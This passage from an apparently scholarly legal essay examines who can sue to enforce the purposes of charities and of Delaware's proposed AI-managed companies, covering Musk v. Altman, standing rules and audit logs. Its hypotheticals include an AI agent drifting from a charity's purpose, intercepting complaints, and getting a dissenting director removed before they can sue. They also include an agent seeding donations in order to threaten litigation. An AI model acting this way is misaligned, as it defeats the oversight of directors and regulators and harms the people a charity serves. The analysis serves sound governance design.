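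The attorney general's filing helped the three trustees. He wrote that he had no information on whether the college was diverting its assets, but that the changes "would not be detrimental to the public interest". Traynor called this the wrong test, because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them. If an AI agent moved money from one good cause to another, an attorney general might tolerate it, but a trustee could insist on the original cause.

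California's nonprofit statute now lets directors and officers sue over a breach of charitable trust, but they must file while in office. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a director continue her case after the board had declined to re-elect her, since otherwise a board could end a lawsuit by getting rid of the person who brought it.

### Donors

Traditionally, a donor who has completed a gift to charity has no more right to enforce its terms than a stranger does, unless the donor expressly reserved that right. *Russell v. Yale University* (1999), reproduced in CALI's online casebook chapter *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, shows how strict the rule can be. John Sterling, who died in 1918, left money in trust for buildings at Yale, and his trustees used some of it to build a quadrangle for the divinity school. In 1996 Yale approved a reorganisation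 that included demolishing large parts of the quadrangle. One of Sterling's heirs sued, along with alumni donors and students.

The Connecticut court held that none of them could sue. Sterling had kept no right to enforce the gift, so he could not have sued even if he had been alive, and neither could his heir. The alumni had given money without restrictions, and the students had not alleged any injury to themselves. The judges added that the plaintiffs' motives were "beyond question".

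Other courts have become more willing to let donors sue. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery, with conditions on the holder's qualifications and research. If UCLA did not meet them, the money would go to another medical school. The donor sued, claiming that UCLA had not appointed a qualified person, and UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue. A California appeal court let the donor proceed. It read the gift as a contract with conditions, and added that even if the gift were a trust, the attorney general's powers would not stop the donor from enforcing it.

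New York had gone further in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). The donor funded an alcoholism treatment centre in instalments and withheld some until he was satisfied that the hospital was following his terms. After he died, his widow sued on behalf of his estate because she thought the attorney general was not vigilant enough. The court allowed the suit, with one judge dissenting, because it considered a donor better placed than the attorney general to keep watch over a gift.

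Model laws have moved in the same direction. Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The second edition (1959) of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of the law that judges often follow, expressly excluded settlors who had no special interest. But section 94 of the third edition (2012) lists the settlor among those who may sue, and its commentary explains that a settlor has a special interest in the trust's purpose.

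The code's rule doesn't cover the many charities that are corporations. In *Hardt v. Vitae Foundation* (2009), two executors had given an anti-abortion charity in Missouri $4.2 million to run advertising campaigns in ten media markets. The charity's president signed a letter accepting the terms. Two years later, the project director who had helped arrange the gift told the executors' lawyer that the charity was spending some of the money on administration. A Missouri court dismissed the executors' suit because the state's version of section 405(c) covers trusts, and this was an outright gift to a corporation. The court told them to notify the attorney general, which they had apparently never done.

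As a result, a donor's standing can depend on a choice of legal form that the donor may have thought unimportant. It is safer to write a right to enforce the gift's terms into the gift agreement. Courts would respect that right even in Connecticut, one of the stricter states.

### A small and defined class of beneficiaries

People who might benefit from a charity usually cannot sue it. In *Warren v. Board of Regents* (2001), two contributors to an endowed accounting chair at the University of Georgia alleged that an administrator had given the chair to an unqualified friend. They argued that, as faculty members, they might have held it themselves. The Georgia court ruled that the "mere possibility" of being chosen did not give them standing. It accepted that people could enforce a charitable trust that gave them a preference, but this trust gave the two contributors no preference.

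A few groups with a special interest have won the right to sue. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), New York's highest court let employees of certain companies challenge the closure of a foundation that existed mainly to help them. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), elderly widows in the Georgetown district of Washington sued to stop the trustees of a free home for poor widows from closing it. The District of Columbia's highest court held that they had standing because the class was small and sharply defined and closing the home was an extraordinary step rather than an everyday management decision.

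Mary Grace Blasko, Curt Crossley and David Lloyd (1993), in *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector*, found that courts consider the size of the class, whether the alleged conduct is extraordinary or fraudulent, and whether the attorney general is likely to act. This makes the test flexible but leaves potential plaintiffs unsure whether they can sue until they have paid for a hearing.

Long devotion to a charity does not by itself give someone the right to sue over how it uses its money. In *Weaver v. Wood* (1997), two lifelong members of the First Church of Christ, Scientist, in Boston sued over failed television ventures that had left its publishing arm with large debts. They argued that the church's leaders had disobeyed the trust deeds of its founder, Mary Baker Eddy. Massachusetts' highest court ordered the case dismissed. It held that members could sue over a personal right, such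 as a right to vote, but that only the attorney general could bring a claim that the church had misused charitable money. The attorney general had received the court papers but had not stepped in.

### Relators

A person with no special interest can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the public's name. Someone who gets this permission is called a relator. In California, the relator pays for the case, but the attorney general controls it and can take it over or drop it. In principle, anyone can become a relator, including people who used the records in a closed archive. This helps when the attorney general agrees with a complaint and lacks the staff to pursue it, but not when the attorney general thinks the charity has done nothing wrong.

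England has a similar filter. Anyone "interested" in a charity can sue if the Charity Commission agrees. As an added safeguard, they can ask a High Court judge for permission if the Commission refuses. For a local charity, two residents of the area can apply without showing any other interest.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk tried most of these routes. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and had given it about $38 million by 2020. He left its board in February 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued in August 2024. He argued that his money had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it by turning the organisation into a closed, profit-making business.

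Musk first asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (March 4, 2025). There was no gift agreement, only emails and similar messages, and she thought it a "toss-up" whether they had created a trust. In a footnote, she accepted that Musk had standing as a settlor "for purposes of this motion", citing the modern trend toward allowing settlors to sue. She also said that if there was a trust, stopping a breach would be in the public interest, and she offered an early trial.

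The same order dismissed a separate claim about self-dealing. Under California's statute, only the attorney general, the corporation, its current members, directors and officers, and people the attorney general has authorized to sue can bring such claims. Musk and his fellow plaintiff Shivon Zilis no longer qualified because both had left OpenAI's board.

They had asked California's attorney general to make them relators, but his office refused in a letter dated April 14, 2025. According to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the letter said that the request did not serve the public interest of Californians, that a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome, and that "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use". Two months earlier, a group led by Musk had offered about $97 billion for OpenAI's assets. According to Tong's *California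 attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the offer and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure.

Musk's lawyers said they might ask a state court to review the refusal. In June the attorney general's office declined to reconsider, writing that there was "no statutory basis" for doing so (MLex, *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, 2025). The refusal did not end Musk's case, because a settlor does not need the attorney general's permission to sue.

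OpenAI challenged Musk's standing again before trial. On January 15, 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that he had standing both as a settlor and through a special interest (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the third Restatement's rule on settlors. The judge answered that California courts had followed the Restatement since *Holt* and now routinely consulted the newer edition. OpenAI also argued that Delaware law should decide who could sue, because the nonprofit was a Delaware corporation. She rejected this argument because the nonprofit's assets and main activities were in California.

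OpenAI also argued that Musk had not given it the money directly. Some went through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI before it had its own tax-exempt status. Much of the rest went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the fund which charities to support. In *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a federal appeals court had held that a donor could not sue a fund over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers distinguished that case because Musk was suing the charity that received the money, and had used his advisory rights to send it there. Donors give so much through intermediaries that the opposite rule would have left many gifts with one fewer person able to enforce their terms.

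This is the most vulnerable part of the ruling. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and a right to advise a fund does not obviously give someone a continuing stake in money the fund has already paid out. Musk wanted any damages to go to charity, so an appeals court might compare him to the pensioners in *Thole*, who would have gained nothing by winning.

The order left for trial the question of whether a trust existed. A gift for a specific purpose can create a trust, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI said he had attached no conditions.

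The jury never answered that question. After a three-week trial, it took less than two hours on May 18, 2026, to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) gives the limit for breach of charitable trust as three years. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until a 2023 Microsoft investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

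Musk then said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). That court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. For now, other donors can usefully cite the trial judge's decision on standing, but it does not bind other courts. Whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust remains undecided.

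Donors are at particular risk of missing the deadline to sue when an entity changes gradually. The time limit usually starts to run when the plaintiff discovers the breach or should have discovered it. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", but that Altman and Brockman then reassured him. A donor may have no breach to prove at the first sign of change, yet may miss the deadline by waiting for proof. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the attorney general may still be able to sue after the donor's time has run out.

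### Harassing suits and missing enforcers

Courts that refuse standing mostly fear that outsiders would bring poorly investigated cases and make charities spend their money on lawyers. They also trust a public official to choose cases more responsibly than a private person with a grievance.

Musk's case gives this fear some support. He ran a competitor, had tried to buy the defendant's assets, and sought to undo its corporate structure. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate what it called his "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). But the judge twice let the trust claim proceed after looking at the evidence, so it was not frivolous, whatever Musk's motives.

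The cases that courts turned away look less like harassment. The Connecticut judges praised the plaintiffs' sincerity. The Missouri executors had a signed agreement and information from someone who had worked on the project. The church in Boston had in fact lost a great deal of money on television. The courts turned these plaintiffs away before they could try to prove their complaints, without finding the complaints baseless.

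The donor rule is therefore a poor filter for bad motives, since a rich competitor can give money as easily as a sincere supporter. The relator rule addresses motives directly, but leaves the decision to an official who may prefer not to get involved. England's approach is better than either because it screens out weak cases and lets a judge overrule the regulator. An American state could copy it by letting a court authorise a relator after the attorney general has refused. That would add a hearing to each case, but the hearing would cost a charity much less than a trial.

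### Who could sue an AI-run charity

The funder of an AI-run charity usually has a better claim to standing than anyone else connected with it, especially if the money went into a trust for a specific purpose. Small donors may also qualify, because the Uniform Trust Code treats everyone who contributes property to a trust as a settlor of their share. If 5,000 people each gave $20 to a trust for tenants' legal advice, each of them might be able to sue. The trust would then have many potential enforcers, but this is also the situation that worries courts most. If the same people gave to a nonprofit corporation instead, most would have no standing in a state that followed *Hardt*.

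Building the agent does not by itself give its developer standing. The developer may know better than anyone why an update changed the agent's behaviour, but as a supplier it can sue only over its own contract. If it donated the software or the money to run it, it could argue that it was also a settlor. A court should be careful with such a claim if the developer also sells computing power to the charity, because it could profit from the charity's departure from its purpose.

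Users are in the weakest position. Tenants who want free advice are like the Yale students, unless the founding document limits the service to a small group. Tenants in that group could rely on *Hooker* if the agent shut the service down, but probably not if it only answered more slowly. Other users would have to apply to become relators.

A human director who disagrees with the agent can sue, at least in California, but should do so before being removed. *Turner* protects a director whom the board removes after the case begins, but not one who raises the problem internally first and is removed before suing. An agent that reads the board's email and can recommend new directors might learn of a complaint in time to have the director replaced. The charity's rules should therefore keep the agent out of decisions about who sits on the board.

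Another AI agent could not sue in its own name because it is not a legal person. American courts have been unwilling to stretch the word "person" in such cases. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a monkey could not sue for copyright infringement because the statute did not expressly authorise animals to sue. But an agent could act through a company, which would be a settlor like any other if it had given money to a charitable trust. An AI watchdog could monitor many charities and use this method to take the worst cases to court. If a hostile agent made small donations to thousands of charities so that it could threaten them with lawsuits, judges would have good reason to tighten the rules on who can sue.

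These routes exist for charitable property. If an AI-run entity's purpose is not charitable, giving it money does not by itself make someone an enforcer.

### The river archive's possible plaintiffs

The river archive's donor gave to a nonprofit corporation for a specific purpose. In California, the donor could rely on *L.B. Research* and Gonzalez Rogers' ruling. In Missouri, the donor would probably lose on standing for the same reason as the executors in *Hardt*. In Connecticut, standing would depend on whether the donor had kept a right to enforce the gift.

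In case (a), where the agent spends $2 million on computers, a director could sue in California. But both directors approved the purchase, so either one would draw attention to their own failure by suing. A third director who had voted against the purchase would be a much better plaintiff, and adding a third director to the board would be a simple safeguard.

The time limit matters in case (b), in which the agent closes most of the archive and saves the income. A donor who sued in the first year would probably be too early. After five years the breach is clear, but the directors would argue that the donor should have sued by the end of the fourth. The donor's best reply comes from *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), in which the California Supreme Court held that each repeated wrong can start a new limitations period. If each year of closure counts as a separate breach, the donor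 could still sue over the last three.

By then the donor might be dead. The gift agreement could therefore give a university library the right to enforce the terms, and transfer the endowment to the library if the archive stays closed for more than a year. The library would then have a reason to check that the records were online, and in California such a contractual interest should give it standing to sue. But because the library would gain if the archive failed, it should have no say in how the archive is run.

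Hydrologists who used the records would have no special interest, but they would make good relators. They want the archive open and are not asking for its money, whereas the main objection to Musk was that he was seeking OpenAI's. Dated evidence of which records had disappeared would strengthen their application.

In case (c) the agent has lawfully switched to satellite measurements. A donor who preferred the old gauges could still have standing to challenge the change, because standing does not depend on whether the claim is right. The donor should lose, but defending the case could use up much of the archive's $300,000 annual budget. The gift agreement could reduce that risk by requiring the donor to submit any complaint about methods to an independent hydrologist before going to court.

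## Standing under company statutes: public benefit corporations and Delaware's draft AI company

Suppose the river archive's donor had bought shares in a company that ran an archive, instead of giving to a charity. Company law would then decide who could sue if the company neglected the archive. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors of a public benefit corporation must pursue a public benefit alongside profit. State officials have also drafted rules for a new type of company that an AI agent would manage.

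### The public benefit corporation

The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

Only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2 percent of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Open Casebook notes that ordinary derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, have no minimum holding.

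The $2 million alternative applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million. In a listed company worth $100 billion, a stockholder with 0.002 percent of the shares could sue. Unlisted companies are much harder to challenge because the alternative doesn't cover them. OpenAI's business was unlisted and worth about $500 billion when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so a 2 percent stake would have been worth about $10 billion.

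The 2019 version of the rule, reproduced in Justia's *§ 367 Derivative suits*, set the threshold only for derivative suits, so a smaller stockholder could try to sue over harm to their own interests. The current version covers every type of action. Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also meet the usual conditions, such as having owned shares when the conduct took place.

A stockholder with enough shares would still find it hard to win. The statute protects directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Stockholders can also vote to remove the public benefit from the certificate, and since 2020 a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough.

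The intended beneficiaries have no claim under the statute, which says that directors owe them no duty because of their interest in the public benefit, so they have to find another legal basis for suing. In 2021, customers sued Vital Farms, an egg producer whose certificate commits it to ethically produced food. They relied on fraud and consumer protection law, alleging that it had misled them about how it treated its hens. Musk and California did not use section 367 against OpenAI either.

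A founder who wanted a reliable enforcer could give 2 percent of the shares to an independent charity committed to the company's stated purpose. The charity would have standing to sue and, unlike most large investors, little reason to put profit ahead of that purpose. But its stake could fall below 2 percent if the company issued more shares, so the founder would need to protect it against dilution.

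### Delaware's plan for AI companies

Delaware corporations need human directors, so an AI agent can run a public benefit corporation only through people who accept its decisions. The state's new proposal would let an agent manage a company directly. In July 2025, Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution giving the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft a law (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025).

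Delaware officials were unsure at first whether they needed a new type of company for AI. Government Technology reported that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission an AI agent probably could not form an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. John Nay, who runs the AI compliance company Norm Ai, had argued in 2023 that the laws of several states did not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company by itself. The two now promote the proposal together.

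The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as manager and a single owner, called the member. AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which officials supervise approved companies and exempt them from some rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company would have to finish its test within 24 months.

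Quinn (2026) reported on November 19, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature, and linked to the June text. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take it up in 2027. Because the draft would impose a tax and fees, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

### The statement of purpose

Every AIC would have to file a statement of purpose containing a "reasonably detailed description" of its business. Ordinary company law does not require this much detail. The purpose could be anything lawful except banking, whether or not for profit. An AIC would have power to act only within its statement, which comes close to the old rule in *Ashbury*, although the draft doesn't say that a contract outside the purpose is void.

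The public register would list the statement and the member's name, and the company's name would have to include "AIC" or the full phrase. Outsiders could therefore recognise an AIC and look up its purpose. They cannot easily do either with a memberless LLC.

However, nobody would have to show that the AI agent's goals matched the statement. The operating agreement must summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", but the draft does not mention the agent's instructions. The member could also change the agent without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stayed correct.

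### Who could act if an AIC left its purpose

Section 81-601 would let a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main court for company disputes, to dissolve an AIC for acting outside its statement of purpose. The court could order a different remedy instead. This would fill a large gap in American law by letting the attorney general enforce a purpose that is not charitable.

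Creditors usually care only about payment, but the draft does not define "creditor" or set a minimum debt. An AIC's founder could therefore give an independent enforcer standing by having the AIC borrow $1,000 from it on a long-term loan. The operating agreement could not take away the lender's right to apply to the court. The loan contract would have to prevent early repayment, because the AIC could otherwise end the lender's standing by repaying the loan.

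The quickest route would avoid the courts. Under section 8009, the sandbox administrator, who is the Secretary of State or a deputy, could immediately suspend or revoke a company's participation and order the AIC to dissolve. The administrator would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the company had acted, or was about to act, outside its authorised purpose or its approved application. Applicants would have to swear that they could shut down their agent. The administrator's power would be about as fast as the Charity Commission's power to freeze a bank account, and it would not depend on the purpose being charitable.

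The third sanction falls on the member. Section 81-303 normally protects the member from the AIC's debts, as long as the AIC has enough capital. The protection ends if the member "caused or allowed" business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose. Section 81-301 requires the AI manager to document every action in a signed record. The member can read all these records, so it would struggle to claim that it did not know what the AIC was doing.

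The draft doesn't say to whom the member would be liable. Since the rest of the section concerns the AIC's debts and wrongful acts, the most natural reading is that people with a claim against the AIC could collect from the member. On that reading, a supplier could collect an unpaid bill for computers whose purchase fell outside the AIC's purpose. Someone whose only complaint was that the AIC had abandoned its purpose would have no claim to collect. A member who had to pay might then recover the money from the AIC, which must reimburse its member unless the liability arose from a breach of the member's own duties or an improper payout.

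All three provisions target companies that act outside their purpose, and they fit badly when a company stops pursuing it. If an AIC ran the river archive, buying $2 million of computers for unrelated work, as in case (a), would clearly be outside the purpose. In case (b), where the agent takes most of the records offline and saves the income, the company does less of what its statement describes but does nothing outside it. The attorney general could argue that this was still "cause" for dissolution, because the grounds listed in section 81-601 are only examples. The administrator could rely on a broader power to stop conduct that harms Delaware's residents. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and a clause requiring an AIC to pursue its purpose actively would be better.

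### What the member controls

Section 81-202 would let the member rewrite the statement of purpose at any time by filing an amendment, without anyone else's consent. The law would treat outsiders as knowing about the change as soon as it took effect. When Hahnemann Hospital broadened its articles, the gifts it already held stayed bound to the old purposes. The draft has no similar rule for an AIC's money, although charitable trust law would probably still protect donations the company had raised for charity.

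The sandbox would provide one check. If a member turned an archive into a trading business, it would be outside the approved application even if it fitted the new statement, and the administrator could suspend the company. But Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez saying that the state wants to "exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" and make it permanent if the tests go well. The check would then disappear unless legislators replaced it. They could copy Denmark, where a foundation's board needs official permission to change its charter.

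Under section 81-702, only the member could sue in the AIC's name. The member would owe the company duties of loyalty and care, but if it breached them, only the member itself could bring the company's claim. As a narrow exception, creditors could enforce the member's obligation to supply capital.

Section 81-702 also gives the agent less power to sue than supporters expect. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". Under the section as drafted, an agent that found its owner draining the company's assets could record the fact but would need the owner's cooperation to sue.

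The member, who owns the AIC, could lawfully take much of its money. Either the member or the agent could decide to pay profits to the member, provided that the AIC kept enough capital. After dissolution, the member would also get whatever remained once the AIC had paid its debts. Suppose an AIC that gave tenants free legal advice switched to trading shares. If the attorney general had it dissolved, the remaining money would go to a member who might have wanted the advice to stop. Under cy-près, a court would instead look for another way to use the money to help tenants.

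### What customers and the public could do

A customer could sue over its own contract with the AIC, but only in the Court of Chancery, however small the claim. A customer that had paid in advance might count as a creditor and could then ask the court to dissolve the company. Other customers who thought the AIC had departed from its stated purpose could only complain to the administrator or, if it had broken the law, to the attorney general. The AIC would have to tell customers where to complain, but not what its purpose is.

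The draft may not allow individuals to be customers. An AIC could test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, these provisions would stop an AIC from advising a tenant. This may be a drafting mistake, because the draft also sets out how counterparties can raise consumer protection complaints.

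Somebody who complained about an AIC would have trouble finding out what happened next. Section 8011 would exempt the records that companies submit to the sandbox officials from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public could read what an AIC was supposed to do but not the reports on its conduct. Quinn identifies this exemption as a major transparency concern.

The officials' decisions would also be largely beyond challenge. A suspended company could appeal the administrator's decision to the Sandbox Committee, whose ten voting members would include the attorney general and the chief justice, or their deputies. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and appoint two other members. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court. If the officials ignored a complaint, the person who made it could not use the state's Administrative Procedures Act, the usual basis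 for judicial review, to make them act.

### No AIC without an owner

An AIC must always have exactly one member. A member that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt stops being a member, and an AIC without a member dissolves. The draft therefore rules out Bayern's memberless company. It also blocks his variant with two companies that own each other, because one AIC cannot be the member of another.

But the draft has no rule about who owns the member. A Delaware corporation can be a member, and this seems to include a nonprofit corporation, which nobody owns. The river archive's nonprofit could form an AIC and let the agent run the archive through it. The AIC's owner would then be an ownerless entity whose two directors had agreed to approve whatever the agent decided. The attorney general could still enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The draft also provides for a human "member representative",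 but that person would act for the owner and have no separate duty to defend the purpose.

Founders could avoid even these limits by not applying, because the draft does not require an AI-run company to become an AIC. The main incentive to become one is protection from liability, which matters most to owners who expect to be sued.

### The case for and against the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on AI-run companies would fail and that giving them a legal identity would make them traceable and provide "a defined target" for damages. Without a lawful way to operate in the United States, they write, such businesses would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the issue, told a meeting in June that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its trading platforms and that nobody was clearly accountable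 when agents' transactions went wrong.

Delaware also hopes to make money. Its taxes and fees on companies already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that, of the plan's two promoters, one would run it and the other's firm is helping to build it.

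Most critics have focused on the liability shield. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Ann Lipton, also a law professor, questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. Jenkins (2026) reports Lipton's view in *Alternative Entities* and asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

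The exception for business outside the stated purpose is a partial answer to Baker. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez omit it from their list of the shield's limits, although it is the only limit that gives the owner a financial reason to keep the agent to its purpose. The exception would be much stronger if the owner could not change that purpose without someone else's consent. Under the draft, an owner who wanted a new line of business could amend the statement first and keep the shield, at least if the new business also fitted the approved application.

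The supporters' argument about accountability is persuasive for people whom an AIC harms, because they would know whom to sue and the company would have to hold some capital. The argument is weaker for people who depend on the company pursuing its stated purpose, because they would have to persuade an official or a creditor to act.

Congress could intervene before Delaware votes. In an October 26 letter, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

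## What an enforcer can find out

Under Delaware's draft, officials could shut down an AI company almost immediately for departing from its stated purpose, but someone would first have to notice the departure. Every enforcer has this problem, and before a lawsuit they all rely mainly on information the entity itself has prepared. An appointed enforcer can usually inspect the same documents as a beneficiary, and an attorney general can demand records once there is a reason to ask. A donor may see only what the charity publishes.

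### Filings, complaints and news stories

According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the financial reports that charities file with American states can reveal excessive pay, self-dealing, mismanagement, fraud, and failure to use assets for charitable purposes. The reports are probably least reliable on the last of these, because accounts record what a charity spent but seldom why.

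In case (a) of the river-archive example, where the AI agent buys $2 million of computers mostly for unrelated work, the accounts would show a large purchase that is plausible for a digital archive. In case (b), where the agent takes most of the records offline and saves the income, the accounts would look healthy. The lawful switch to satellite data in case (c) might not appear in the accounts.

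Charities must also report what they did in some filings. On Form 990, the main federal return for American charities, a charity states whether it has stopped or significantly changed any of its programs. An archive with a single donor would probably file the version for private foundations, Form 990-PF, where it would list its largest charitable activities with statistics such as the number of people served. An honest answer would expose case (b), since hardly anyone can use a closed archive. But the archive's two directors approve whatever the agent decides, so they would probably sign whatever return it drafted.

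In England and Wales, trustees must explain each year how they carried out their charity's purposes. They must also report serious incidents, which the Charity Commission's *Casework and registrations data* defines as adverse events that cause or risk significant harm, such as injury to the people a charity serves or loss of its money. The Commission received about 3,100 of these reports in the year to March 2026, according to the law firm Stone King (2026). Incident reporting works best for sudden events. If an agent removed a few records every week, the trustees might never see an incident to report.

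The regulator's view of charities as a whole has the same weakness. The Charity Commission's *Charities face increasingly complex attacks warns regulator* lists accounts, trustees' annual reports and serious incident reports among the main sources for its yearly risk assessment. Public registers add the names of a charity's trustees, but they would not show that the trustees leave every decision to software.

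Complaints and whistleblowers are more likely to reveal how a charity makes its decisions. The Charity Commission received 546 whistleblowing disclosures in the year to March 2025, and 54 percent came from employees, according to Withers' *Charity Commission reports on whistleblowing disclosures made between 2024 to 2025* (2025). Charity Times' *Increase in whistleblowing reports concerning governance failures* counts 303 about governance and 96 about financial harm. Insiders can see that a board has stopped asking questions long before the charity's finances suffer. Reporting it is risky, however, and the Commission notes that people who are not legally workers have no statutory protection if they do.

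Press reports have prompted some of the most important cases. Delaware opened its review of OpenAI in response to news of the company's plans, and newspapers exposed the Cup Trust after the Charity Commission had closed its file. But the law professor Evelyn Brody warns in *Whose Public?* (2004) that press accounts of charity disputes can oversimplify or contain mistakes, and appear only if editors think them newsworthy. Editors probably would not cover the quiet closure of an archive of river levels.

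### How abuses come to light

Nobody has good figures on how enforcers discover that a charity has left its purpose. Brody explains that most enforcement never leads to a published court decision, and many cases settle without publicity. The best figures cover fraud by people who use their jobs to enrich themselves at their organisation's expense.

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated around the world. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audits 15 percent and management reviews 13 percent. External audits exposed only about 2 percent, although 83 percent of the organisations had external auditors for their financial statements. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and those that external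 auditors found had typically lasted 18 months.

Nonprofits accounted for 10 percent of the cases, so the figures mostly describe companies and governments. They also leave out undiscovered frauds and those that outside auditors deterred. Drift without personal gain may be harder to detect than fraud, because no money is missing and nobody at the charity is living beyond their means.

A charity that consists of an AI agent and two passive directors has no employees to report fraud. Employees' tips were the most productive source of information in the study, exposing nearly a quarter of the frauds. Internal audits and management reviews, which together exposed another 28 percent, also need people inside the organisation who are willing to question what it does.

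Customers and suppliers would remain as possible complainants. In case (b), a hydrologist who could not open a record might complain, but probably to the archive, where the agent would answer the email. In case (a), the company that sold the computers would have no reason to complain.

ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 11 months in organisations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months in those without one. Better-run organisations may be more likely to have such a channel, so the channel may not explain the whole difference, but it costs little enough to be worth copying. The archive's website could carry a complaint form that sends each message directly to the attorney general or an appointed enforcer, without passing through the agent.

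### What an AI agent's records add

Most of human trustees' reasoning goes unrecorded. The minutes may show only that they discussed and approved a purchase, and trustees in Guernsey can usually keep their reasons confidential. An AI agent does everything through software, which can record each instruction it receives, each file it opens, and each message and payment it sends. Delaware's draft would require an AI manager to document every action.

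An enforcer could learn things from a full log that no trustee's minutes record. In case (a), the log could show when the agent first looked at computer prices, whether it considered a smaller purchase, and whether it ever consulted the purpose clause. It could also show that the directors approved the purchase eight seconds after the agent proposed it, which would be strong evidence that they had not thought about it.

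If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a person who spent one minute on each action would need about three years of full-time work to read one year's log. That rate is plausible given how many steps the agents in *3D GameDev Arena* took to build one game.

The enforcer may not be able to get the log. A small charity would probably rent its AI model over the internet, so the vendor would hold some of the records. The vendor might delete them after a fixed period, or give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. An appointed enforcer has rights against the trustee, but usually none against the trustee's suppliers. An attorney general can subpoena a vendor, though California's complaint about OpenAI's answers suggests that this does not always produce much information.

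Vendors publish information about their models but choose what to disclose. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive on the company's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

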